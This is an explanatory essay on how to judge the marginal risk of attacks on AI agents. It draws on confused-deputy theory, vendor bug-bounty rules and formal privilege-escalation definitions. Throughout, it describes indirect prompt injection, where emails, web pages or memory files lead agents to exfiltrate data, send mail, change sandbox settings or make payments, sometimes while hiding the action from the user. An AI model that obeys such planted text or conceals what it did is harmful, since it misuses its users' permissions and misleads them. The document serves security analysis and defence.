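# How much risk an attack on an AI system adds when attackers already have other access

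## Attackers, permissions and agents that read strangers' text

The marginal risk of an AI system is the harm its owner should expect from attackers with the system in place, minus the harm the owner should expect without it. The situation without the system is the baseline. Makers of AI systems sometimes dismiss reports of attacks that work only for someone who has already broken into the victim's computer and could do the same damage without the AI, often with good reason. But it is a mistake to dismiss an attack that works for someone who has only the victim's email address. Telling these cases apart takes a few concepts from computer security, most of them decades older than language models.

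### Principals, permissions and boundaries

A principal is a person, organisation or program to which a computer system grants permissions. Each permission covers one particular form of access, so permission to read a file is separate from permission to change it. Saltzer and Schroeder set out these terms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. They also called the principal the unit of accountability, because it is responsible for what happens under its name. An employee who logs in to a company's mail server, for example, becomes a principal there, with permission to read one mailbox and send from one address, but not to read a colleague's mailbox.

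A program normally runs with the permissions of whoever started it. A word processor can open any document its user can open, and so can a malicious program that the same user started by accident. Attackers value code execution, the ability to run programs of their choice on a machine, because someone who can run code as a given user can do more or less whatever that user can do there.

A security boundary is a line between principals that a system's maker promises to enforce. Microsoft lists these boundaries for Windows in its criteria for deciding which reported flaws deserve a security update. For example, one user must not be able to read or tamper with another user's data without authorisation, and an unauthorised machine elsewhere on the network must not be able to reach the code and data on a customer's device. The same document names some lines that Microsoft does not promise to enforce.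 The best known is between an administrator and the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system. Administrators can already switch off security features and uninstall security updates, so a flaw that lets an administrator into the kernel does not, by default, get a fix.

The remaining term, *attack surface*, is defined in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as every point on the edge of a system where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. A mailbox has a large attack surface by design, because it accepts text from anyone who knows the address. This was tolerable for most of the history of email, because mail programs displayed the text on a screen, where it did harm only if it exploited a bug in the program or persuaded the human reader to act on it.

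### What an agent is

An agent is a language model connected to tools with which it reads data and acts for a user. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, gives a similar description in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It describes at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions, sometimes with little or no human oversight. The actions are discretionary in that an agent's next step depends on the task and on whatever it has just read, whereas an ordinary mail filter moves messages according to a rule that somebody wrote in advance. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from traditional software in the same way.

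Kim and colleagues divide an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which collect information (searching, reading a file), and execution tools, which change something (writing a file, sending an email, running a command). The agent uses both in a loop. The scaffolding software assembles a text containing the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request, and the model continues it. If the continuation contains a request to use a tool, for instance to fetch this morning's messages, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text and returns the full text to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The model has no access of its own, so each tool call runs with whatever permissions the user or the company gave the agent.

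### One stream of text

Once the software has fetched this morning's messages, they sit in the same text as the developer's instructions and the user's request. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks of this sort, explains that software turns sources of very different trustworthiness into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments on which a model operates. According to the paper, the same layers of the model process all the tokens, and no hard line in the architecture separates instructions from data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model contains neither instructions nor data, only a "next token" to predict.

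In an SQL injection, an older kind of attack, a visitor to a website types database commands into a form field, and the database executes them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the visitor's text is inserted, so the database can never interpret that text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) puts attacks on agents in the same family and explains why this remedy does not work for them. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but English has no such grammar, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Developers can wrap outside text in delimiters, label it as untrusted or add a warning. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends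 all of these as engineering practice but finds that none of them is a hard security boundary.

In an indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that an agent later reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never types anything to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open. Text on the page that was invisible to human visitors was enough to steer it. They also anticipated attacks on personal assistants that read email, reach personal data and send messages, when few such assistants existed. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV, which the recruiter's screening system treats as an order to put the applicant through to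 interview.

The attacker here is a content author, someone who can put text where an agent will read it but has no account, password or other access to the system. If the attack works, the agent carries it out with its user's permissions, which makes the agent what security engineers call a confused deputy. The defender's problem is therefore one of authorisation, as Narisetty and colleagues argue, because the damage is a leaked record or a transfer of money rather than an offensive sentence.

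Models ignore most of the instructions that attackers plant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts worked. Every model failed some of the time, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models do better under harder conditions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts in one general test, and never in 129 scenarios with a browser agent. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark for these attacks.

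Low attack success rates are less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying, and repeated attempts by email cost almost nothing. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* covers tests on a model from late 2024 that has long been superseded, so the absolute numbers are out of date, but the differences between them are still informative. Attacks that the testers wrote for that model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best ready-made attack. In another test, on five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

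### A mail assistant and four attackers

Suppose a company gives its employees a mail assistant, an AI agent that can read everything in its user's mailbox and send messages from the user's address. In the simplest version, it sends them without asking first. It has no other tools, so it cannot run programs or open files elsewhere on the machine. Such a product is plausible. Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, describes giving Claude access to an inbox and warns against letting it send messages without the user's approval.

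An agent that can read and send a user's email gives an attacker everything needed to steal data. Strangers can put text into the mailbox, it holds confidential material, and the permission to send could be used to exfiltrate that material, meaning to move it to a place the attacker controls. David C's rule of thumb for the worst case is to imagine giving the attacker the agent's tools directly. Here, a stranger would be able to search the user's mail and write to anyone in the user's name.

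Attackers differ, though, in their starting access, which is everything they can already read, change or run before using the AI system. The table lists four attackers, from the most starting access to the least.

| Attacker | Starting access | Way to reach an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (malicious software) running as the user | Code execution with the user's permissions, which usually means the user's files and mail | Operates the assistant as the user would |
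| Author of a code repository the user opens | Chooses files that end up on the user's machine; gets code execution if the user runs them | Text in the files, or programs among them |
| Colleague with a lesser account | Own mailbox, plus whatever the company shares with that account | Internal messages and shared documents |
| Stranger | Can send email to the user | The email |

A repository is a folder of source code, with its history, that programmers share. Opening one may mean only looking at it or also running the scripts that came with it, and running them gives the repository's author far more starting access. The mail assistant in the example never looks inside a repository, but many programmers also use a coding agent, which reads a repository's text much as the mail assistant reads mail. The colleague is an awkward case for a different reason, being already inside the company's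 network but not having crossed the boundary between one user and another.

Kim and colleagues also rank attackers by access, but they count access to the agent itself: external attackers who can only alter what the agent reads, then those who can write its input, then those who control its internals. That ranking suits a study of agents, but it leaves out too much for assessing marginal risk, because malware that has never touched the assistant may still be able to copy the user's mail off the disk. The two rankings agree about the stranger, whom Kim and colleagues call the external attacker and describe as the most constrained of the three and highly realistic. Criminals have begun to write text aimed at AI assistants. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails meant to manipulate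 these assistants as well as the people who use them.

For each of the four, the added risk depends on what the assistant makes possible, easier or harder to notice. A stranger could always write to the user and ask for a confidential contract, but would usually fail. With the assistant in place, the stranger may get the contract without the user taking any part in the decision. Malware could already read the mailbox, so the assistant gives it no new access, but might save the malware's operator from searching ten years of messages for the three that matter. A message the assistant sends is harder to notice because it comes from the user's real account and looks like ordinary business. The competition that He and Zharmagambetov describe also tested concealment. Participants tried to make the agent take a harmful action while its final reply, often the only thing a user sees, gave no sign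 of it.

Any of these changes can add to the expected harm, which weights how bad each outcome would be by how likely it is. Each change is measured against a baseline in which the company still has email, its employees still fall for some phishing, and malware still gets onto some of their machines. The marginal risk of an alarming attack may therefore be close to zero, or even negative if the assistant catches more fraudulent messages than it acts on.

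## The argument that equivalent access makes an AI attack irrelevant

Dismissing an AI attack on grounds of equivalent access means arguing that the attacker's starting access already allows everything the attack would achieve. Raymond Chen, a longtime Windows engineer at Microsoft, applies the same reasoning in a series of posts about security reports that describe no security problem. The posts share a title, *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*. The line comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, as jpluimers (2025) points out in *No, You Are Not Getting a CVE for That*. Two characters are stuck in an airlock, and one of them has a plan that would work only from the other side of the door. Chen uses the line for attacks that work only for someone who is already inside.

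### Two reports about Windows

Chen (2010) discusses a buffer overflow in a driver, a piece of software that runs inside the Windows kernel. If a program called the driver with certain strange parameters, the driver wrote past the end of its block of memory, which can let an attacker take control. Windows let only administrators make that call. Chen agrees that the bug needs fixing but denies that it is a security bug, because an administrator who wants to damage the machine can do so directly and has no reason to attack the kernel in such a complicated way.

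Chen (2024) describes a report of a flaw in a DLL, a library of code that programs can load. The DLL kept a function pointer (the address of code to run) in memory, and anyone who overwrote it could make the program run their own code instead. To demonstrate this, the reporter wrote a small program that asked Windows for full access to the victim program, got it, and changed the pointer. But full access already let the attacker start new code inside the victim program, so they gained nothing by changing the pointer.

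The reporter answered that the full-access step only stood in for a different bug that would let an attacker write any value to any address in the victim program's memory, and that a real attacker would find such a bug first. Chen replied that such an attacker could take over the program in several other ways, and that any library with function pointers would work just as well. The vulnerability is the bug that let the attacker write to memory. Chen had considered a wider group of attackers than the demonstration covered, and the reporter's claim still failed.

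Simon Farnsworth, a reader of that post, described the general pattern in a comment. An attacker has permission to do something that a component cannot do unless someone with the same permission modifies it. The attacker modifies the component, then reports it as vulnerable because it did what it was not supposed to be able to do. Chen (2023) gives the practical test, which Microsoft asked of another person who had reported a vulnerability: "what can the attacker do that they couldn't do without this issue?" That person, whose attack began with the victim running a malicious program, did not know.

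The test depends on what the platform already allows. Another reader objected that on a closed platform such as the Xbox, any unapproved program counts as a compromise, even one with few permissions. Chen answered that the vulnerability would then be whatever let the program onto the system, and that what the program did afterwards would still not be a separate vulnerability.

### Five premises

Applied to an AI system, the argument runs as follows.

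1. The attacker has starting access A.
2. The attack on the AI system yields B, some set of things the attacker can then read, change or run.
3. Everything in B already lies within what A allows by other means.
4. The route through the AI is no cheaper, stealthier or wider in scale than those other means.
5. Everyone who can launch the attack has A.

Therefore the attack adds no marginal risk.

An attack adds no risk if everyone who can launch it could get the same results without it, and if the AI gives them no reason to try more often, no better chance of going unnoticed and no more victims for the same effort. This conclusion applies only to that attack, and another attack on the same system may add a great deal of risk. It also doesn't follow that the maker should leave the bug unfixed, as Chen's kernel driver shows.

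In the mail assistant example, a researcher might report that malware running as the user can edit the assistant's settings file to make it forward every message to an outside address. The attacker starts with the ability to run code with the user's permissions and gains a copy of the user's mail. If the malware can already read that mail on the disk, premise 3 holds. Premise 4 also seems to hold, because copying the mail directly is at least as quick, and forwarding hundreds of messages from the user's own account might leave evidence in the sent folder. If only programs running as the user can write to the settings file, premise 5 holds too, and the maker can reasonably close the report.

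Now suppose the assistant can edit its own settings, and sometimes does so when an incoming email contains instructions to do so. A stranger who knows only the user's address can then launch the same attack. The researcher's demonstration still begins with malware, but closing the report would now be a serious mistake.

### Why cost and reach go unstated

Disputes over a report are usually about premise 3, because the report itself contains most of the relevant evidence. A reviewer can take a few minutes to compare the access a demonstration starts with to the results it produces. Premise 5 covers everyone who might launch the attack, so a single demonstration can't establish it.

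On Windows, the operating system's rules often determine who can launch an attack. Chen (2013) describes a report that anyone who created a file with a certain name in a certain folder could later force the machine to restart. Microsoft promised a fix but did not count the problem as a vulnerability, because only administrators can write to that folder. Folder permissions are easy to look up, but other cases are less clear. In *Resolving security issues sometimes involves its own degree of managing people's egos* (2019), Chen recalls a report whose demonstration required administrator rights and so failed the hatchway test. Microsoft's engineers studied the code and found no way to carry out the attack without those rights, but they were not confident that none existed, so they fixed the problem anyway.

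With an AI agent, it is harder still to rule out other routes. Text reaches the model from emails, web pages, shared files and the output of other tools. A researcher testing an attack will choose the most convenient route, which may be to edit a file on their own laptop. A reviewer may then conclude that an attacker needs access to the disk. The demonstration does need it, but the same text might also arrive in a calendar invitation. Chen had to check for a similar problem in the 2024 report about the DLL. Before he could dismiss the report, he had to determine whether the first step of the demonstration stood in for something else.

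Premise 4 goes unmentioned for a different reason, which is that in Chen's cases it hardly needs an argument. A roundabout attack on the kernel saves an administrator no effort. A language model, though, can do work that would otherwise take up a person's time. Imagine criminals with malware on 1,000 machines, and suppose that a person needs two hours to find anything worth stealing in each mailbox. Searching them all would take 2,000 hours, so the criminals leave most of the mail unread. If each victim's assistant can do the search in a minute, every mailbox becomes worth searching. The malware has the same access as before, but the expected harm is much greater. (The criminals could also copy the mail and search it with a model of their own, in which case the victim's assistant accounts for less of the increase.)

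A judgement that AI gives attackers nothing new can become outdated. Google (2023) published criteria for AI bug reports that excluded using an AI product to do something harmful "that is already possible with other tools". One example was finding a vulnerability in open-source software, which public code-scanning tools could already do. Google was right about what was possible. But by 2026, its AI agents were finding flaws that people had missed for years and scanning huge codebases faster than any security team could, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). An attacker with similar tools could do at scale what was already possible in 2023, and the old rule's wording did not account for scale.

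### How vendors write the argument into their rules

Microsoft published a severity scale for AI vulnerabilities in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) and has since revised it. In the version online in June 2026, the rating of a prompt injection depends on what the attacker can do to somebody else. An injection is Critical if it lets the attacker exfiltrate another user's data, or take privileged actions on another user's behalf, with no action by the victim (a "zero-click" attack). If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to Important. The phrase "another user" excludes attacks that affect only the attacker.

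Microsoft does not consider it a vulnerability when someone extracts a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. This fits the argument, since knowing the instructions does not by itself give anyone permission to do anything. Under its 2023 criteria, however, Google accepted such reports if the prompt contained sensitive information. Earlier versions of Microsoft's scale also covered poisoning (tampering with a model or the data that shapes it) and rated it Low if it affected only the attacker. The June 2026 version no longer has a table for poisoning.

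The same document's rules for harmful content come closer to the full argument. Microsoft investigates content about chemical or biological weapons if it contains information that is not readily available to the public, which in effect tests premise 3 using publicly available information as the baseline. Microsoft also directly considers how hard the harm is to do, as premise 4 requires, in a category for malicious uses that covers AI that can "significantly reduce the effort, expertise, or resources" needed.

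Google separates attacks on oneself from attacks on other people in much the same way. It has long excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, from its bug bounties. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google explains that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact on users is hard to assess. In 2025 Google moved AI reports into a separate bounty programme, and it says in its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* that this made the scope clearer to researchers.

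Google's new AI bug bounty program pays for what an attack does to a victim and treats prompt injection as only the means. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. Yet the examples of qualifying bugs in OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* include an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and another that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. An attack that changes a victim's account or data in one of Google's flagship products can earn $20,000, but a prompt that makes the model say something odd to the person who typed it earns nothing.

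The OpenClaw project applies the argument to its agent, which people install on their own machines. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, attributes the agent's popularity to features such as access to local files, links to messaging platforms and long-term memory, but warns that it has limited built-in security controls. An early version of OpenClaw's *Security* page (2026) stated that the assistant could run any shell command, read and write files, and send messages to anyone.

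The OpenClaw agent keeps its long-term memory in ordinary text files, so someone who edits those files can influence what it does later. OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, in a copy from March 2026, excludes reports of attacks that need write access to them, on the grounds that anyone who can edit the files has already crossed the boundary around the trusted operator, the person who runs the agent. Once the operator has installed a plugin, the policy gives it the same trust as any other program on the machine, so a report that a malicious plugin behaves maliciously does not qualify. Anthropic takes a comparable position on folders that a user has chosen to trust. The OpenClaw policy also excludes prompt injection, unless the attack gets past a boundary such as a login check, a restriction on tools or a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach).

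Such rules are far from universal. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that only 18% mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies. Among policies that took a position on each type of attack, ten accepted reports of prompt injection and four excluded them, while three accepted reports of jailbreaks and eight excluded them. No policy excluded unauthorised access to data. The companies' reasons for exclusions included a lack of demonstrable impact, behaviour that they expected from a model, and results that nobody could reliably reproduce. Two said that they could not patch the problem. Of these reasons, only the lack of demonstrable impact has much to do with equivalent access. A company may have good grounds for refusing reports it cannot act on, but a problem that is hard to fix can still cause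 harm.

### What the argument does well

A company that investigates every security report at length will soon run out of reviewers. Chen (2026) describes a report claiming that an attacker could disable Windows security features by changing certain settings, but only administrators can change those settings. He compares this to calling a door lock insecure because it opens from the inside. Such reports arrive so often that Chen wrote his post without realising he had already published one about the same mistake.

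AI tools have made the problem worse. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty programme for open-source software. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers. Keverenge notes that Google had complained in March of both hallucinated bugs and low-impact ones. The argument from equivalent access gives reviewers a quick way to deal with reports of real behaviour that has no security consequences, but it doesn't help with hallucinated bugs.

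A small project needs this even more than Google does. OpenClaw has no bounty programme or budget for paid reports, and its policy mentions the volume of findings from AI scanners. For the fastest review, it asks researchers to show an effect on one of its documented trust boundaries and explain why none of the exclusions applies. Researchers who can do neither may realize that they have nothing to report.

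The argument also helps developers identify what to fix. If Microsoft had responded to the 2024 report by protecting that one function pointer, an attacker who could write anywhere in the program's memory would have used another. The useful repair is to the bug that lets the attacker write there. Extra protections still have value, and Chen lists several that Windows uses to limit the damage when an attacker exploits a bug, including one that the reporter had quietly switched off for the demonstration. But Chen regards them as secondary defences, and Microsoft still has to fix the underlying bug.

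### Does OpenClaw's exclusion of injection follow?

The argument supports the exclusion for memory files, as long as the attacker edits the files directly. Someone with that access to the operator's files can usually do worse than plant a false memory. The argument does not support the exclusion for prompt injection. A stranger who emails the agent starts with only the ability to send email, but if the agent obeys the message, the stranger gets the use of whatever tools the operator has given it. OpenClaw's online documentation in May 2026 said that, by default, the agent may run commands on its host machine without asking for approval. The March policy says that the sandbox is off by default. Running commands on someone else's computer goes well beyond emailing them, so premise 3 is false for the stranger and premise 5 is false for the attack.

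OpenClaw's exclusion must therefore have a different basis, which its policy states fairly openly. The policy says that the model is "**not** a trusted principal" and that readers should assume injected content can manipulate it. Security is supposed to come from the controls around the model, such as logins, limits on tools, sandboxing and approval of commands. On this view, an injected agent that stays within its permissions has exposed no flaw in OpenClaw's code, because OpenClaw never promised that the model would resist injection. A vulnerability report should show that one of the surrounding controls failed.

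This is a defensible way for a volunteer project to divide the work, because the project cannot make every language model immune to injection and could receive endless demonstrations of models following planted instructions. It does count injection when it is part of a larger failure. Rapid7 lists one such flaw, numbered CVE-2026-45001 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In versions of OpenClaw before 2026.4.20, a prompt-injected model with access to an owner-only tool could make lasting changes to settings that the operator was supposed to control, including the sandbox rules. This flaw counted because the injection crossed a boundary that OpenClaw had promised to enforce.

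But this reasoning concerns what OpenClaw has promised, while marginal risk depends on what attackers can do. If the software draws no boundary between an email's author and the operator's tools, an attack by email crosses no boundary, however much damage it does. The premise that the model is untrustworthy implies a greater risk, because anyone whose text the agent reads may be able to use its permissions. OpenClaw's documentation accepts this for people whom the operator allows to message a shared agent, warning that each of them can steer the same permissions and might use the agent's tools to exfiltrate data.

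OpenClaw acknowledges that some risk remains. Its threat model, *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, in a copy from September 2026, repeats that injection without a boundary bypass is out of scope for vulnerability reports, but it also lists indirect injection as a threat, with malicious web addresses and poisoned emails among the routes. It says that the models it recommends largely respect the markers OpenClaw puts around outside content, but that a persistent attacker can still wear this protection down. Operators should therefore limit the agent's tools so that they can do no more damage than the operators are willing to accept. OpenClaw's *Security* page from October 2026 describes another safeguard. On most chat channels, a stranger who messages the agent directly gets a pairing code, and the agent does not process the message. This limits who can give the agent orders, but it does not check who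 wrote the web pages and emails that the agent reads for its owner.

The exclusions for prompt injection and for memory files could also leave out an attack by someone who controls only a web page. Suppose the page gets the agent to save a false instruction in its memory, and the agent acts on it a week later. The page's author never had write access to the memory files, so the reason for excluding attacks on memory does not apply. But the first step is a prompt injection that stays within the agent's permissions, so a reviewer could close the report on that ground.

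Microsoft and Google would treat a comparable attack on their own products very differently from OpenClaw. If an email made an agent send its user's files to a stranger with no action by the user, Microsoft would rate the flaw Critical and Google would pay for the report. Both companies have more control over their products than OpenClaw does, including the default permissions, so they have less reason to leave the problem to the customer. Microsoft's general rules for Windows also address the defence that a product was working as designed. If a vulnerability combines with by-design behaviour to produce a more serious kind of vulnerability, the more serious rating applies. The OpenClaw project calls its permission to run commands without approval an intentional choice about the user experience. Under a rule like Microsoft's, that choice would raise the severity of any injection that OpenClaw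 accepted as a vulnerability.

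## Whose permissions carry out the attack

When a stranger's email gets the mail assistant to send out a contract, the assistant relies entirely on the user's permissions. The stranger never logs in, and the mail server receives an ordinary request from an account that is allowed to send mail. In 1988, Norm Hardy described the same kind of failure in a compiler and called the compiler a confused deputy.

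### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which turns source code into a working program, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file told the compiler to send its debugging output there. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

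Restricting where the compiler can write doesn't solve the problem. Blocking writes to other directories would stop customers from sending output there, which they have good reasons to do. Blocking writes to the compiler's own directory would affect people with proper access who might want a file in it. Blocking only the name of the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the output was correct until somebody added the licence. Hardy explains that the compiler then had "authority stemming from two sources", the customer and its own licence, and no way to indicate which one to use.

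Tymshare first let programs switch between two sets of permissions, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, and a customer who can't write to the billing file has no capability for that file to give.

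### The assistant as deputy

*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) reduces the confused deputy to four conditions: someone lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, that person sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. The stranger's email meets all four if the assistant obeys it.

Hardy's story is an imperfect fit, because his customer ran the compiler, whereas the stranger only writes something that the assistant reads while working for someone else. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the term "confused deputy" for cases closer to the original, such as when an employee asks a company's agent for everyone's salaries and the agent fetches them from a database that the employee can't open. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also applies the term to injected agents, describing the agent as authorized but the use as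 unintended.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that an agent's decisions are probabilistic, that its authority comes from several parties at once, and that the attacker's request arrives inside a document or email instead of as an explicit command. They describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user's task was read-only, and the second agent pays. The payment service can verify the credential it receives but cannot detect that an email caused the payment.

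Common toolkits for building agents don't close this gap by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, assuming an attacker who "controls content, not code". All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but none checks by default whether the agent should make a particular call with a particular amount and destination. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a model output that would change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change. A separate check against a list of approved accounts blocked the same call.

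Hardy's capabilities would help here in principle. An assistant with a capability for only one conversation couldn't send a contract to anyone outside it. But Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies capabilities from end to end, and they note that a capability as broad as "the email API" still gives an agent too much access. Narrow capabilities are also hard to make because people ask an assistant to deal with anything urgent and leave it to find the messages and recipients, whereas Tymshare's customers named the file they wanted.

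### Why SQL injection is a misleading model

David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that security staff who have worked on web applications often mistake prompt injection for a new form of SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection almost completely, so people who expect an equivalent for language models may put too much trust in a product marketed as stopping prompt injection.

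David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, as Tymshare eventually did, but David C doubts that anyone can fully repair a language model. The designer's job is then to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high. David C fears that AI will follow the same pattern as SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when databases were a core part of many websites but few sites had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of data leaks.

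His article also includes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't send mail from the user's address, so an assistant that has just read the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

### A formal definition

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, turn a similar idea into a definition of privilege escalation. An action escalates privilege if any principal who influenced it lacks permission for it when it happens. In symbols, let I(a) be the set of principals who influenced action a, and let P(u, a, t) mean that principal u has permission for a at time t. Then a escalates privilege at time t exactly when

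there is some u in I(a) for which P(u, a, t) is false.

Influence includes supplying a value that the action uses, such as a recipient's address, and steering the choice of tool or next step. The definition does not depend on whether anyone meant harm or whether the text looked like an instruction.

Suppose the action is to send a contract from the user's address, and the company's rules let only the user do that. The stranger's attack escalates privilege if anyone who influenced the action lacked permission to take it. The user influenced it by asking the assistant to go through the morning's mail, and the stranger influenced it by writing text that led the assistant to choose the contract and the recipient. Because the stranger had no permission to send the contract, the action escalates privilege.

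Suppose the user injects a prompt into their own session that gets the assistant to ignore its standing instructions and send the contract. Apart from the developer who wrote those instructions, only the user influenced the action. The user is allowed to send the contract, so there is no escalation, however strange the prompt. Microsoft and Google likewise set aside attacks that affect only the attacker.

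Users can still escalate privilege in their own session if the agent has permissions they lack. An employee who asks for everyone's salaries is the only influence on the request but has no permission to read them. Pasting in a stranger's text also changes the result, because Buckley and Schroeder de Witt count the text's author as an influence, no matter who gave the text to the model.

### Why the text alone is not enough

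The definition depends on who wrote what, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that a defence needs this information. Their proof compares two runs of an agent in which the user makes the same request and the model receives exactly the same text. In one run, a document in that text comes from a colleague who has permission for the action the agent is about to take. In the other, an attacker without that permission wrote the same document.

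A defence that examines only the text and the user's request, and always gives the same answer to the same input, must treat the two runs alike. It will therefore either allow an unauthorised action in the attacker's run or block a legitimate one in the colleague's.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's proof shows that no text-only defence can stop every unauthorised action while allowing every authorised one. They state the result more strongly, saying that no deterministic defence of this kind can guarantee that it never admits an unauthorised action. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a defence that refuses everything gives that guarantee, as they acknowledge. A verified sender's name at the top of the document would let the defence tell the two runs apart, but the defence would then be relying on the mail system that verified the name.

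The result concerns the worst case, so filters and training models to resist injection are still worthwhile because they can make successful attacks rarer. Records of authorship are also not enough on their own. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that permissions alone can't select the action the user wants from several that everyone involved is permitted to take. That choice requires the user's request and something able to interpret it.

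### What the guarantee assumes

Conflux puts a check between the model and its tools. The check can't observe which texts actually swayed the model, so it counts everyone whose text has entered the run. It then allows an action only if all of them have permission. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action escalates privilege under this rule, given five assumptions:

- Every action the rule covers goes through the check.
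- The records identify everyone who influenced the action.
- The software applies the rule correctly.
- The action that runs is the one the software checked, under permissions that are still current.
- The list of influences is not empty and contains no unknown authors.

They call accurate authorship the most contestable of the five. Suppose a trusted colleague copies a paragraph from a stranger's email into a shared document. If the document lists only the colleague as its author, the check may allow an action it should have refused. Conflux assumes its records never lose an author in this way. It also assumes identities are genuine, but an attacker with a colleague's password can impersonate that colleague.

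Even a complete record of who wrote each message may not show everyone who influenced the model. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an attacker who controls a message gateway. The attacker forwards an honest message from one person and holds back another that contradicts it. This changes what the model does, even though every recorded author is honest.

The guarantee also leaves out much of what makes a mail assistant dangerous. It does not cover messages, which Conflux handles under separate rules for visibility and consent, or the safety of particular recipients, amounts and destinations. The theft of the contract can count as escalation under the definition if the company treats sending from the user's address as a permission, but the theorem does not guarantee protection against it.

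The rule also makes the agent less useful. Each new author can only reduce what the agent may do, so once an assistant reads a stranger's email, it spends the rest of that run without any permission the stranger lacks. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest performing sensitive actions before reading untrusted text, or reading that text in an isolated branch. They don't measure how much useful work an agent could still do, and their benchmark runs covered only tasks that read data without changing anything.

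### Ability and permission

Conflux is about what an attacker is permitted to do, but the argument from equivalent access is about what the attacker is able to do. Miller and Shapiro drew a closely related distinction in *Paradigm Regained* in 2003. A permission lets a program act on something directly, whereas its "authority" includes every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs. If Alice can read a file and sends Bob copies of the text, Bob can learn what it says without permission to open it. Authority in this sense is close to "ability" as used in this comparison.

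In the mailing-list thread *Permity* (Nicol, 2026), Alan Karp gave the example of a website's home page. Only the administrator and the web server may open the file, so someone who looked only at permissions might think secrets were safe there, but the server shows its contents to every visitor. In the same thread, Mark Miller described the confused deputy as one of many bugs that give someone more authority than anybody intended.

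The two tests can give different answers.

| Who influences the agent | Permission for the action | Ability without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger who sends an email | No | No |
| Malware running as the user | No | Yes |
| User injecting their own session | Yes | Yes |
| Employee copying 100,000 customer records | Yes | Only slowly |

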